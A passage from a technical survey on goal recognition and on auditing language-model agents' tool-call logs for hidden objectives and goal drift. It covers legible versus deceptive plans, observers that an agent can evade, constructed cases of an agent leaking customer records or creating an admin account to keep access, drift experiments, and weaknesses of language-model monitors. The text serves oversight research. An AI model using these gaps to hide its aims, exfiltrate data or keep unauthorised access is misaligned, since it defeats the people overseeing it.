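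Other extensions replace the fixed budget with a model of how agents behave. Wayllace and Yeoh (2022), in *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents*, consider agents with limited rationality whose actions have uncertain results. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (2024) trains a machine learning model to predict the WCD for a given environment and type of behaviour, then adjusts the environment to lower the predicted WCD. In experiments with people, the redesigned environments made participants' goals easier to recognise. This approach is more realistic than assuming optimal agents, but it only estimates the worst case and can't guarantee it.

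### Legible plans

An agent that wants to be understood can choose a legible plan, one that distinguishes its true goal from the alternatives early. In the airport hall without the barrier, a passenger for the international gate can go right first and then up. This takes six steps, the same as going up first, but the first step reveals the passenger's goal.

The agent's planner has to predict what an observer will infer, and it can do this by running a goal recogniser on its own plans. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* does so in four steps:

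1. Generate up to 200 different plans for the true goal.
2. After each action in each plan, calculate the posterior that an observer would have at that point.
3. Compare each posterior with the ideal, in which the true goal has a probability of 1, and average the results over the whole plan.
4. Subtract a penalty, γ times the plan's cost, and choose the plan with the highest score.

The recogniser scores each goal by the ratio c(G) / c(G, O), as Kaminka and colleagues do, and weights it by exp(ratio/τ), where τ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the goal with the highest ratio. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the passenger's first step is to the right. The ratio is 1 for the international gate and 6/8 for the domestic one, so the international gate has a probability of 0.92. After a second step right, the domestic gate's ratio falls to 6/10 and the international gate's probability rises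 to 0.98. That probability averages 0.97 over all six steps of this route, compared with 0.65 for the route that goes up first.

Making a plan more legible doesn't lengthen it in the airport, but it often does elsewhere. The table compares the chosen plan with an optimal plan in five of the nine domains tested. A legibility of 2 means the chosen plan scored twice as high, and a cost of 2 means it was twice as long.

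| Domain | No cost penalty: legibility | Cost | γ = 0.01: legibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Block words | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Grid with keys | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Network intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the campus domain, a plan that was 10% longer was about 30% more legible. In network intrusion, where even a few actions rule out most goals, longer plans were no more legible. Without a cost penalty, some plans in package delivery and block words scored higher because they included loops of actions, which a human observer would probably find more confusing than helpful. A small penalty removed much of the extra cost, but with γ = 0.1 nearly all the gains in legibility disappeared too.

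These scores measure what a particular recogniser would infer. The researchers didn't test them on people, but they cite earlier work by Anca Dragan and colleagues in which people preferred to work with a robot arm that moved legibly.

How legible a plan is also depends on what the observer knows. In one example, a rescue robot searches a building while a commander follows its position on a map that doesn't show obstacles. If the robot goes round some rubble, the commander may think it is heading for a different room. The planner therefore has to calculate legibility using the commander's map and cost using the robot's. It chooses to cross obstacles because that route keeps away from the other rooms.

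### At most j goals, or at least k

An agent can use the same calculation to make its goal clear or to hide it. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) expresses both aims in terms of the number of goals that an observer still considers possible when the plan ends.

Their observer knows the domain model and the candidate goals but doesn't see actions directly. Each action produces an observation, and different actions can produce the same one. The observer keeps a belief b, which is the set of all states the agent might be in. After an observation o, the new belief is

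b′ = {s′ : some action leads from a state in b to s′ and produces o}.

A candidate goal remains possible if at least one state in the final belief satisfies it. A plan that achieves the true goal is j-legible if at most j goals remain possible, and k-ambiguous if at least k do. A 1-legible plan therefore leaves only the true goal possible.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, apply both definitions to a single plan. A truck has to deliver two packages. Two are available at factory A and two at factory B, so there are six possible pairs. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package comes from, while a hostile observer can't tell the packages apart. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer is left with four possible pairs and the hostile one with six. If it takes both from factory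 A, the friendly observer knows which packages it has, while the hostile observer still has six possibilities. The plan is then 1-legible to the friendly observer and 6-ambiguous to the hostile one. This works only because the observers have different sensors and the agent knows what those sensors can detect.

The definitions don't require the agent to reveal its goal early. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a robot that assembles either chairs or tables while an observer sees the type of part it is holding. Both products have legs, so the robot can make its task clear by starting with the seat of a chair. But a plan that starts with the legs and adds the seat last is also 1-legible, because only the observer's final belief counts. A score that averages over the whole plan would be more useful to an observer who needs to intervene.

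Finding these plans is much harder than ordinary planning because the planner must track sets of states. With n facts there are up to 2ⁿ states and 2 to the power of 2ⁿ sets of states. The 2018 experiments used small problems with five candidate goals and allowed three of them to remain possible. Even so, the planner took an average of 204 seconds on the problems with blocks and found no suitable plan for 3 of the 15.

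Legible planning works only if the agent cooperates. An uncooperative agent can use the same recogniser to find an ambiguous plan, or begin with a legible plan for a false goal. In the airport example, if a passenger for the domestic gate starts with one step right, the recogniser gives the international gate a probability of 0.92, and the detour adds only two steps. An observer used to legible behaviour may be especially easy to fool this way. Requiring every agent to act legibly would make ambiguous behaviour suspicious, but it wouldn't expose an agent that convincingly imitates one with a different goal.

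### Choosing where to look

An observer who can't change the environment or the agent may still be able to choose what to observe. This is called active goal recognition. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with an agent heading for either a green or a purple goal. The observer can place one monitor, which goes off if the agent passes it. A monitor on the way to both goals will probably go off but reveal very little. It is more useful on a square that only an agent heading for the green goal is likely to cross.

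Suppose an agent going to the green goal crosses that square with probability 0.8, one going to the purple goal crosses it with probability 0.05, and the priors are equal. If the monitor goes off, the probability of the green goal rises from 0.5 to 0.8/0.85 ≈ 0.94. If it doesn't, the probability of the purple goal rises from 0.5 to 0.95/1.15 ≈ 0.83.

To use silence as evidence over a longer period, the observer has to keep track of where the agent might be as well as where it might be going. Zhang and colleagues use a joint belief j(s, g), the probability that the agent is in state s and has goal g. At each time step, the observer first predicts the agent's next move,

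predicted(s, g) = sum over previous states s′ of P(s | s′, g) · j(s′, g),

then multiplies each value by P(o | s, u), the probability of the new observation o if the agent is in state s and the observer is in state u. Finally, it rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of a goal, b(g), is the sum of j(s, g) over all states. If the observer looks at an area and sees nobody, every combination that puts the agent there loses probability.

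The observer chooses where to go next by trying to maximise the sum of b(g)² over all goals, which is the probability it expects to assign to the true goal. This sum is 0.5 when two goals are equally likely and 1 when the observer is certain. In the monitor example, the informative square gives an expected value of 0.79, while a square that both agents are equally likely to cross leaves it at 0.5.

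An observer planning several moves ahead has too many possible observations to check, so Zhang and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures. Each simulation tries an action for the observer, draws a goal and a position for the agent from the current belief, generates an observation and updates the belief. After 100 simulations, the observer takes the action with the best average result, then repeats the process at the next step.

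The researchers tested this on grids with obstacles and three candidate goals. The observer could see only a 5-by-5 area in front of it, and the agent had private costs that made its routes look inefficient. They compared tree search with a greedy rule that always moves towards the agent's most likely position, and with two observers that used a passive recogniser based on Masters and Sardina's current-state formula. One of these two observers moved at random, while the other searched for the agent and followed it. The table shows how often the true goal had a probability above 0.5 when the agent arrived, with 50 tasks per column.

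| Observer | Small grid, starts 3 squares away | Small grid, 7 squares | Large grid, 3 squares | Large grid, 10 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive recogniser, random movement | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Passive recogniser, follows the agent | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Joint belief, greedy rule | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Joint belief, tree search | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The joint belief accounts for much of the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues gave both inference methods the same observations, the joint belief did better in every condition, because the passive recogniser learns nothing from moments when the agent is out of sight. Tree search recognised the goal earliest when the observer started close to the agent, but the greedy rule was twice as successful when the agent started far away on the large grid. There the search looked only about four steps ahead, usually too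 few to find the agent, so most of its simulations showed little difference between the possible actions. The greedy rule avoids this problem but assumes that getting closer to the agent helps, which may not be true outside navigation.

Active recognition needs no help from the agent, but it assumes that the agent won't react to being watched. If an agent heading for the green goal notices the monitor and walks around it, the monitor detects nothing, and the observer becomes 83% confident that the agent is going to the purple goal. This mistake is possible because the joint belief counts the lack of a detection as evidence, whereas a passive recogniser would have stayed undecided. Zhang and colleagues leave agents that respond to the observer for future work. For now, their method is best suited to observers that the agent can't detect, such as a drone at high altitude.

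## Auditing an AI agent's action log for hidden or drifting goals

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools, such as functions that query a database, edit a file or send an email. The model reads the result of each call before choosing the next. The surrounding software can record every call, producing an ordered list of actions much like a recogniser's observation sequence. An auditor could use this log to look for a hidden objective, meaning an undisclosed goal that the agent pursues outside its assigned task, or for goal drift, in which the agent gradually departs from its assigned goal during a run.

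Seven arXiv searches found no study that ran a planning-based recogniser on a language-model agent's action log, although such work could exist elsewhere. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* uses language models as the recognisers and takes its observed plans from classical benchmarks. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers what a language model has learned to value, but from pairs of text completions instead of actions. *IR³* (2026) also infers a model's objective from its outputs and describes such after-the-fact audits as rare.

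Two other studies come close. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves in a grid world with optimal ones, but the researchers chose the agent's goal. They write that there is no established way to reliably attribute goals to such agents. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), agents use tools to solve formal planning tasks one action at a time, and a single action with unmet preconditions ends the run. Logs from that set-up would already be in the form a recogniser needs, so it would suit a first test.

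### Writing a domain model for tools

The auditor first has to describe each tool as an action with preconditions, effects and a cost, because tools don't come with this information. According to *DADL* (2026), a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools, supplies each tool's name, description and input format. This is enough to call the tool, but it doesn't formally specify what must be true before the call or what changes afterwards.

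Some developers already specify tools' preconditions and effects for purposes other than auditing. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) borrows the idea from STRIPS and PDDL to hide tools that an agent doesn't need for its next step. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a formal precondition and blocks any call that doesn't meet it. An auditor could reuse these descriptions, which developers call contracts.

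Language models can also write contracts. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested this on 100 synthetic tools for tasks such as managing a calendar. Given each tool's name, description and input and output formats, the models averaged an F1 score of 0.99 for preconditions but only 0.80 for effects. Adding documentation didn't improve the score for effects. In one case, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of a specific event.

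Records of the state before and after each call largely solved this problem. With these records and the documentation, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 for preconditions and 0.98 for effects, and 77% of its contracts matched the correct ones exactly. However, the tools only simulated their effects, and Babu and Iyer supplied a fixed vocabulary of facts. They also warn that real records may leave out rare behaviour. This especially matters for an audit, because an agent with a hidden objective may use a tool in an unusual way. The contracts list only what a tool produces, so somebody would still have to add the facts it makes false. For example, after an agent deletes a file, it is no longer true that the file exists.

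*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write whole PDDL models from plain-language descriptions and repair them using error messages from a checking program. A planner then solved the resulting problems. With GPT-5.4, this method solved 90% to 100% of problems in four sets of planning tasks, compared with 7% to 49% when GPT-5.4 wrote the plans directly. These results are encouraging, but a recogniser needs the right cost for every candidate goal, and a model that leaves out a shortcut, as in the lift example, can still produce a valid plan for the assigned task.

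Several features of AI agents need special care in the model:

- **Arguments.** Uploading a file to the company's archive and uploading it to an outside server may be the same tool call with a different address. If the model leaves out the address, the recogniser can't tell a backup from a leak.
- **Reading.** Agents spend many calls looking things up. In a classical model, where the agent already knows the full initial state, all of this looks like wasted effort. The modeller can avoid this by adding facts such as "the agent knows what the file contains" and making them preconditions of later actions.
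- **Failed calls.** If the agent tries to open the payroll and the system refuses, the attempt may be good evidence of its goal. But no valid plan can contain an action with unmet preconditions, so the model needs a separate action for trying.
- **General-purpose tools.** A tool that runs any command the agent types has no short list of effects. The auditor would have to divide it into many smaller actions, such as deleting a file or changing a password, and would probably miss some.

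Action costs are also difficult to choose. Babu and Iyer's contracts include an optional cost for delay or expense, but goal recognition requires costs that reflect which actions the agent tends to avoid. An agent that hasn't been trained to be quick may do little to avoid an extra call.

### A worked example

In a constructed example, a company asks an agent to prepare a monthly sales report, and the auditor worries that the agent might copy customer records outside the company. Every action costs 1.

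| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | None | Agent has database access |
| Query sales | Database access | Agent has the sales totals |
| Write report | Sales totals | Report exists |
| Submit report | Report exists | Report is submitted |
| Export customers | Database access | Customer file exists |
| Compress file | Customer file exists | Small customer file exists |
| Upload file | Small customer file exists | Customer records are outside the company |

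So far, the log contains three actions: log in, export customers and compress file. The shortest plan for submitting the report doesn't comply with this log and takes only the first four actions in the table. A plan that complies must also export and compress the customer file, for a total of six actions.

The shortest way to copy the records is to log in, export the table, compress it and upload it. This plan takes four steps and is consistent with the log. The model also includes longer methods. Without the export tool, the agent would have to read the table in two halves and save the result. If it couldn't compress the file, it would have to split it and upload three parts. Either method takes six steps in total.

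With β = 1, the 2010 formula gives these likelihoods:

- for the report, 1 / (1 + exp(6 − 4)) ≈ 0.12;
- for copying, 1 / (1 + exp(4 − 6)) ≈ 0.88.

The auditor also needs priors. Suppose that, before the run, the auditor considers the report 99% likely and copying 1% likely. The posterior of copying is

(0.01 × 0.88) / (0.01 × 0.88 + 0.99 × 0.12) ≈ 0.07.

Given the log, copying is about seven times as probable as before, but the report is still the far more probable goal. The result depends heavily on two numbers that the auditor has to choose.

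| Prior of copying | Posterior with β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 36% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 86% |

Depending on the prior and β, the same three tool calls can thus justify anything from near certainty that the agent is harmless to strong suspicion. Readers can therefore learn very little from a posterior published without the prior and β.

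### When to raise an alarm

An alarm is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs its cost. Suppose a human review always stops a leak, and a leak costs 50 times as much as a review. A review is then worthwhile when the probability of copying is above 1/50, or 2%, so the auditor should review the run in the example. If the only response were to shut the agent down and lose its work, and a leak cost five times as much as that, the threshold would be 20% and the auditor should let the agent continue. A sensible system would have several responses, such as pausing uploads at a low probability and ending the run at a high one.

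If the probabilities are right, about 13 in 14 alarms at the 7% level will be false. This may be acceptable for a quick review, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading them carefully. Checking the posterior after every action also gives each harmless run many chances to cross the threshold. If 1% of harmless runs cross it at some point, a company with 10,000 runs a day will get about 100 false alarms a day.

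The auditor can improve on the formula by estimating the likelihood from ordinary logs. The formula's value of 0.12 implies that roughly one in eight agents working on the report would export and compress the customer table for no reason. If past logs show that only one in a thousand does this, and the other figures stay the same, the posterior probability of copying is about 90% instead of 7%. If one in five does it, the posterior is about 4%. Measuring this rate requires many runs that the auditor trusts to be harmless, and the result may become outdated when the company changes the agent's model or instructions.

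The recogniser can also raise a false alarm when suspicious actions have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the user asked the agent to back up the customer table while it was working on the report. If the backup has the same costs as copying, 4 and 6, and the priors are 95% for the report, 4% for a backup and 1% for copying, the posteriors are 72%, 22% and 6%. The backup is four times as probable as the leak, and the recogniser can't distinguish them until the agent chooses where to send the file.

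Even a correct alarm doesn't prove that the agent is hiding anything. *GIST-CMTF* (2026) describes "wrong-goal execution", in which an agent makes a workable series of tool calls for a goal its user didn't intend. An agent that misunderstands an ambiguous request could leave the same log as one with a hidden objective.

### Missing and combined goals

Suppose the agent has some goal other than finishing the report or copying the records. It logs in, creates a new account and gives that account administrator rights, perhaps to keep its access after the task ends. Neither listed goal needs the last two actions. For both goals, complying with the log has a cost of 6 and not complying has a cost of 4, so the likelihoods are equal and the posteriors match the priors. The recogniser therefore still assigns a 99% probability to the report goal.

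This answer has a high probability because the candidates' probabilities have to add up to 1, not because the report explains the log well. Masters and Sardina's rationality measure gives some warning, since it falls to 4/6 ≈ 0.67 when no listed goal accounts for all the actions. But a careless agent that made two unnecessary calls would get the same score. The auditor could add a candidate called "something else", but a planner can't calculate the cost of reaching an unspecified goal, so someone would have to make up its likelihood. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* generates its own candidate goals, which could reduce the number of missing goals but wouldn't guarantee a complete list.

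An agent can also finish its task and serve another aim. Suppose the agent that exported and compressed the customer table next uploads the file, which raises the posterior of copying from 7% to 16%. It then queries the sales data, writes the report and submits it. Each goal needs only four of the seven actions now in the log, so both have a cost difference of 7 − 4 = 3. The posterior of copying therefore falls back to 1%, although the log contains the entire theft.

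Using "report and copying" as a candidate goal corrects part of this error. A plan for both goals takes seven actions, and the agent could do the two tasks in either order, so the cost difference is zero and the likelihood is 0.5. If this candidate replaces copying on the list, with the same 1% prior, its posterior is about 10%. The posterior isn't higher because the 2010 formula doesn't raise the likelihood above 0.5 when the steps could be done in another order at the same cost, as in the pasta example.

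A simple rule against sending customer records to outside addresses would have caught the upload immediately. The recogniser may be more useful before the upload, when no single action has broken a rule. It can still help later if the harm depends on a combination of permitted actions, provided the combination is among the candidates.

The number of candidate goals grows quickly when side aims can be combined. With 20 possible side aims, there are 21 candidates if the agent pursues at most one alongside its task, and 211 if it may pursue up to two. The recogniser solves two planning problems per candidate, so 211 candidates require 422 problems after each action. Landmarks could eliminate some candidates first, at the risk of eliminating the right one.

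### When the goal changes partway through

The 2010 formula fits one goal to the whole record, so if the agent's goal changes, its early actions still count in favour of the old goal.

In another constructed example, an agent's task is to buy shares in ten low-emission companies, one company per action. After six purchases, it switches to fast-growing companies with high emissions, and has bought shares in four of these so far. The alternative goal is to own shares in ten fast-growing companies. The table shows what the recogniser infers with β = 1 and equal priors.

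| Actions used | Cost difference: low-emission | Cost difference: fast-growing | Posterior of fast-growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 14 − 10 = 4 | 16 − 10 = 6 | 12% |
| Last four, starting after the sixth purchase | 8 − 4 = 4 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 97% |

On the full record, four purchases are wasted if the agent's goal is to buy low-emission shares, and six if its goal is to buy fast-growing ones. The original goal therefore remains more probable until the agent has bought six fast-growing shares. A longer record of good behaviour delays detection further, so an agent that had made 60 correct purchases before switching could make almost 60 wrong ones before the ranking changed.

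Restarting solves this by treating the state after the sixth purchase as a new initial state, so the earlier purchases no longer count as evidence about the agent's current goal. This requires a complete description of the new initial state, which the auditor may be able to reconstruct from the results of the tool calls.

The auditor doesn't know when the goal will change, so the recogniser has to restart repeatedly, for example by using only the last four actions. With a short window, it responds quickly to a change, but a few unrepresentative actions can easily produce a wrong result. If the fast-growing goal has a prior of 1%, its posterior is only 2% after one such purchase, 22% after four and 67% after six. A lower alarm threshold would catch the change sooner but would also produce more alarms about agents that made a single mistake.

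### Experiments on goal drift

Language-model agents have drifted from their assigned goals in experiments. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents could check companies' emissions, buy and sell shares, and view their holdings. Their instructions were either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available shares forced a choice between the two.

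In one test, the agents managed the fund for 30 simulated quarters while the researchers applied four kinds of pressure:

- news articles about the fund's poor performance or its rivals' success;
- emails from unhappy investors and staff;
- unrelated technical questions, to distract the agent;
- favourable news once the agent had started to drift.

None of the messages directly told an agent to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal, compared with a run without pressure. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift score was 0.2. If the share rose under pressure, the score was zero.

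The four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a basic instruction to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with one to minimise emissions. The more capable models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted most from the profit goal. Telling the agents to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another test, the agents had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to minimising emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made purchases that counted as drift, though it was sometimes slow to sell high-emission shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the profit phase lasted 16 quarters. Agents were generally more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy more of them. Arike and colleagues suspect the agents were continuing patterns from their earlier behaviour, but most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't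 statistically significant.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models and the profit goal. All of them, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed practically no drift over 30 quarters. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a similar test with a planned change of goal after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time.

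Menon and colleagues used a score that can return to zero:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in correct shares − money in wrong shares) / total budget.

An agent scores 0 if it has put everything into the correct shares, 0.5 if it has divided the money equally and 1 if it has put everything into the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues' score is cumulative, so earlier purchases still count against an agent that corrects itself. The newer score measures the agent's position at a particular time. Restarting a recogniser has a similar effect.

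The researchers also tried a hospital simulation in which the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, despite pressure to prioritise the sickest. They measured drift as the fraction of all patient pairs that an agent put in the wrong order. Most of the newer models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini, so inherited drift depends on the task as well as the model.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a rule to follow throughout. Comments in the code argued against the rule. For example, one rule was to skip a security check to save time, and the comments urged agents to keep it. GPT-5 mini broke this rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it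 rarely drifted. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 seldom broke either rule, although Grok drifted away from privacy in another test.

To catch these changes, a planning-based recogniser would have needed each goal written as a set of facts, so the auditor would have had to replace "maximise profit" with something like "all the money is in fast-growing shares at the end of the quarter". The domain model would have needed each share's emissions and growth rate, and the candidate goals would have had to include the competing goal. In the coding tests, the domain model would also have needed the arguments of each call, because in one test whether the agent obeyed the rule depended only on whether a setting called "anonymize" was true or false.

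The recogniser would have had to restart every quarter, and when a new model took over, to avoid attributing GPT-4o mini's purchases to its successor. Failing to sell shares is harder to catch because, under the standard definition, a missing action is never evidence. If the log is complete, the auditor can treat each quarter as a finished plan and remove from the model any sale that didn't happen. Then, if the agent still holds high-emission shares, no valid plan achieves the low-emission goal.

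In most of these tests, the recogniser would have added little. The researchers knew the competing goal in advance and had already classified every share or line of code, so they could measure drift by counting. A recogniser would be more useful in the test with a $5 billion target, where buying high-emission shares was at first the right way to reach the final goal. A simple count would have wrongly flagged those purchases as drift, while a planner with the target in its model would have classified them as necessary steps.

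Neither counting nor planning shows why an agent strayed. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes "commitment drift", in which the goal drops out of the agent's later context, from "binding drift", in which the agent keeps the goal but loses track of what the goal refers to. An agent that buys the wrong shares may have abandoned the low-emission goal or confused two companies. In Menon and colleagues' tests, many models identified the correct goal but didn't sell the shares they had inherited. Keeping those shares counts as drift by the researchers' definition, but it isn't clear evidence that the agents wanted something else.

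### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

*What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) identifies 20 assumptions in research on model-based goal recognition, many of them unstated, and infers which default seemed to apply when a paper didn't specify. Language-model agents fit some of these defaults unusually well. Their tool calls are separate actions, the usual kind of observation, and a reliable log contains no false ones. The log may also be complete, whereas most recognisers are designed to handle gaps. The auditor can process the log during the run or afterwards.

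Many other defaults are doubtful or wrong:

| Default assumption | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| The environment changes only when the agent acts | Users and other programs edit the same files and databases |
| Each action has one predictable result | Searches return different results, and calls can fail |
| There is one agent | An agent may share a task with others or take over from one |
| The observer knows the domain model | The auditor has to infer what many tools do |
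| The agent has a single goal | It may finish its task and pursue something else |
| The goal never changes | Drift experiments show changes in behaviour during a run |
| All goals are equally likely at the start | The assigned task is usually far more likely than a hidden objective |
| The agent ignores the observer | Some models can tell that researchers are testing them |
| The agent prefers cheaper plans | It may repeat calls or continue an earlier pattern |
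| Agent and observer have the same model | The agent may misunderstand a tool or not know what a file contains |

The auditor can easily replace equal priors, and earlier sections describe methods for uncertain results, incomplete models and wasteful agents. But an AI agent can break most of the default assumptions at once, which is harder to handle. Masters and Vered found that researchers tend to start with the defaults and relax them gradually, so a method that handles one difficulty often doesn't handle the others.

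Masters and Vered's survey found that changing goals had received the least study. Chris Baker and colleagues studied them in 2005, but few researchers followed. For future work, Masters and Vered suggest, for example, studying agents that change their minds and goals that the recogniser has to infer without a list of possible goals. An audit for drift and hidden objectives would need to solve both problems. Masters and Vered also note that a recogniser can treat several unordered goals as one combined goal, but not goals that the agent must achieve in sequence. To represent a plan to make money first and reduce emissions later, the model therefore needs extra facts that record which phase the agent has reached.

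### Language models as monitors

Alternatively, a language model can read the log and judge what the agent's actions are leading to. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 short action records in five areas: academia, law and contracts, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. Half of the records lead to an unethical action. The model sees only the steps before the first openly unethical one and has to predict how the record will end. In one example from academia, an agent publishes admission criteria, adjusts how much each one counts and discusses which applicants suit which staff. Each step looks normal, but together they make it possible to secretly favour certain applicants.

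People had an average F1 score of 0.91, although the researchers excluded participants who scored below 0.3. GPT-5.4 scored 0.82 and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, scored 0.84. GPT-5 mini scored 0.85, but it had also generated the records. A monitor that labels every record unethical scores 0.67, the same as the smallest Qwen3 model. Three specialised safety models scored between 0.18 and 0.26, probably because they screen for openly harmful content.

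The researchers also calculated how the monitors would perform if only 8% of records led to harm. They took this figure from estimates of how often users make malicious requests, because they had no direct estimate for agents. At that rate, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful records and clears 90% of harmless ones would still raise more false alarms than true ones. The table shows results for some of the models tested.

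| Monitor | Harmful records missed | Alarms that are correct, if 8% of records are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 52% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 90% |

The researchers considered a monitor useful if it missed no more than 25% of harmful records and at least 70% of its alarms were correct. No model met both conditions. If only 1% of records were harmful, as in the constructed audit, about one in 17 of Gemma's alarms would be correct. Models stronger than GPT-5.4 have since appeared, so current monitors may do better.

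These monitors don't need a domain model or a list of goals, which makes them much easier to use than a planning-based recogniser, but they have different weaknesses. When the Qwen3 models wrongly cleared records, the most common errors in their reasoning were trusting official-looking procedures and judging each step in isolation. A recogniser that compares plan costs isn't affected by a step's wording, and it always considers the steps together. A combined system might use a language model to suggest candidate goals and a planner to compare them, but it would still depend on a correct domain model.

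Such a system might still miss the admissions scheme. An honest admissions process also involves publishing criteria, adjusting their weights and discussing applicants. If a dishonest agent takes the same steps at the same cost, the posterior equals the prior. To distinguish the two, the recogniser would need more detail in the log, such as which criteria the agent changed and which applicants benefited.

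## What behaviour alone can reveal about an AI agent's objectives

A more detailed log helps an observer detect a rigged admissions process only if an honest process would have left different details. Much of the theory behind this limit comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the observer infers a reward function instead of choosing from a list of goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the infinite set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal.

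### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot can leave a parcel in the post room, 3 steps away, or at the loading bay, 5 steps away. Each step subtracts 1 from its reward, and the robot always goes to the post room. The reward might be 10 for the post room and 0 for the loading bay. But the robot would make the same choice if the reward for the loading bay were 9, or even 11, because the two extra steps would subtract more than the extra reward. The table shows what the robot would do with each of these three loading bay rewards if a closed door made the route to the post room 5 steps long.

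| Reward for post room | Reward for loading bay | Net values, door open | Choice | Net values, door closed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 7 and −5 | Post room | 5 and −5 | Post room |
| 10 | 9 | 7 and 4 | Post room | 5 and 4 | Post room |
| 10 | 11 | 7 and 6 | Post room | 5 and 6 | Loading bay |

While the door stays open, the observer cannot tell which of these robots is making the trips, however many there are. A reward that is the same for every action in every state is an even simpler explanation, and it always fits because it makes all behaviour optimal, as Amin and Singh (2016) note in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

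A goal recogniser has the same problem, but its list of candidates can hide it. Given the candidates "parcel in the post room" and "parcel at the loading bay", it would choose the post room with high confidence. Each candidate represents a single reward function that rewards only one destination. The robot that values the loading bay at 11 isn't on the list, so the recogniser would wrongly predict that it keeps going to the post room after the door closes. If that robot were added to the list, the result would be a tie.

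These calculations assume that the robot always takes the best option. If it chooses with some randomness, as in Ramírez and Geffner's model, the observer can also infer from its choices how much better the best option is. With β = 1, the robot in the last row would go to the post room only 73% of the time, so 20 trips there in a row would be strong evidence against that explanation. But with β = 10, it would go there 99.995% of the time. The observer can learn only the product of β and the difference in value, so the ambiguity returns if β is unknown, as it does with an unknown bias.

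Observing an agent in different settings can remove much of the ambiguity about its reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for agents whose choices are random in a particular way, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from behaviour in sufficiently different environments. Behaviour under two different discount factors, which set how much less the agent values a delayed reward, is also enough. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses several agents that share a reward but act under different conditions. These results require the reward to stay the same across settings, which an auditor can't take for granted with an AI agent.

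### When the observer knows the objective but not the beliefs

Even an observer who knows what an agent is trying to maximise may be unable to predict its behaviour in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an agent that acts as if it has an internal causal model of the world and always picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They assume the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the results of every decision in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The observer's data include the utility itself and examples of every decision.

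Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in a new environment if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. The two definitions are equivalent when there are only two possible decisions.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, but the observer sees only each patient's blood pressure (level 0 or 1), treatment and result. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients on a drug that holds blood pressure at level 1. The AI may have either of two internal models, A or B. Each pair of entries gives the results of treatments 0 and 1.

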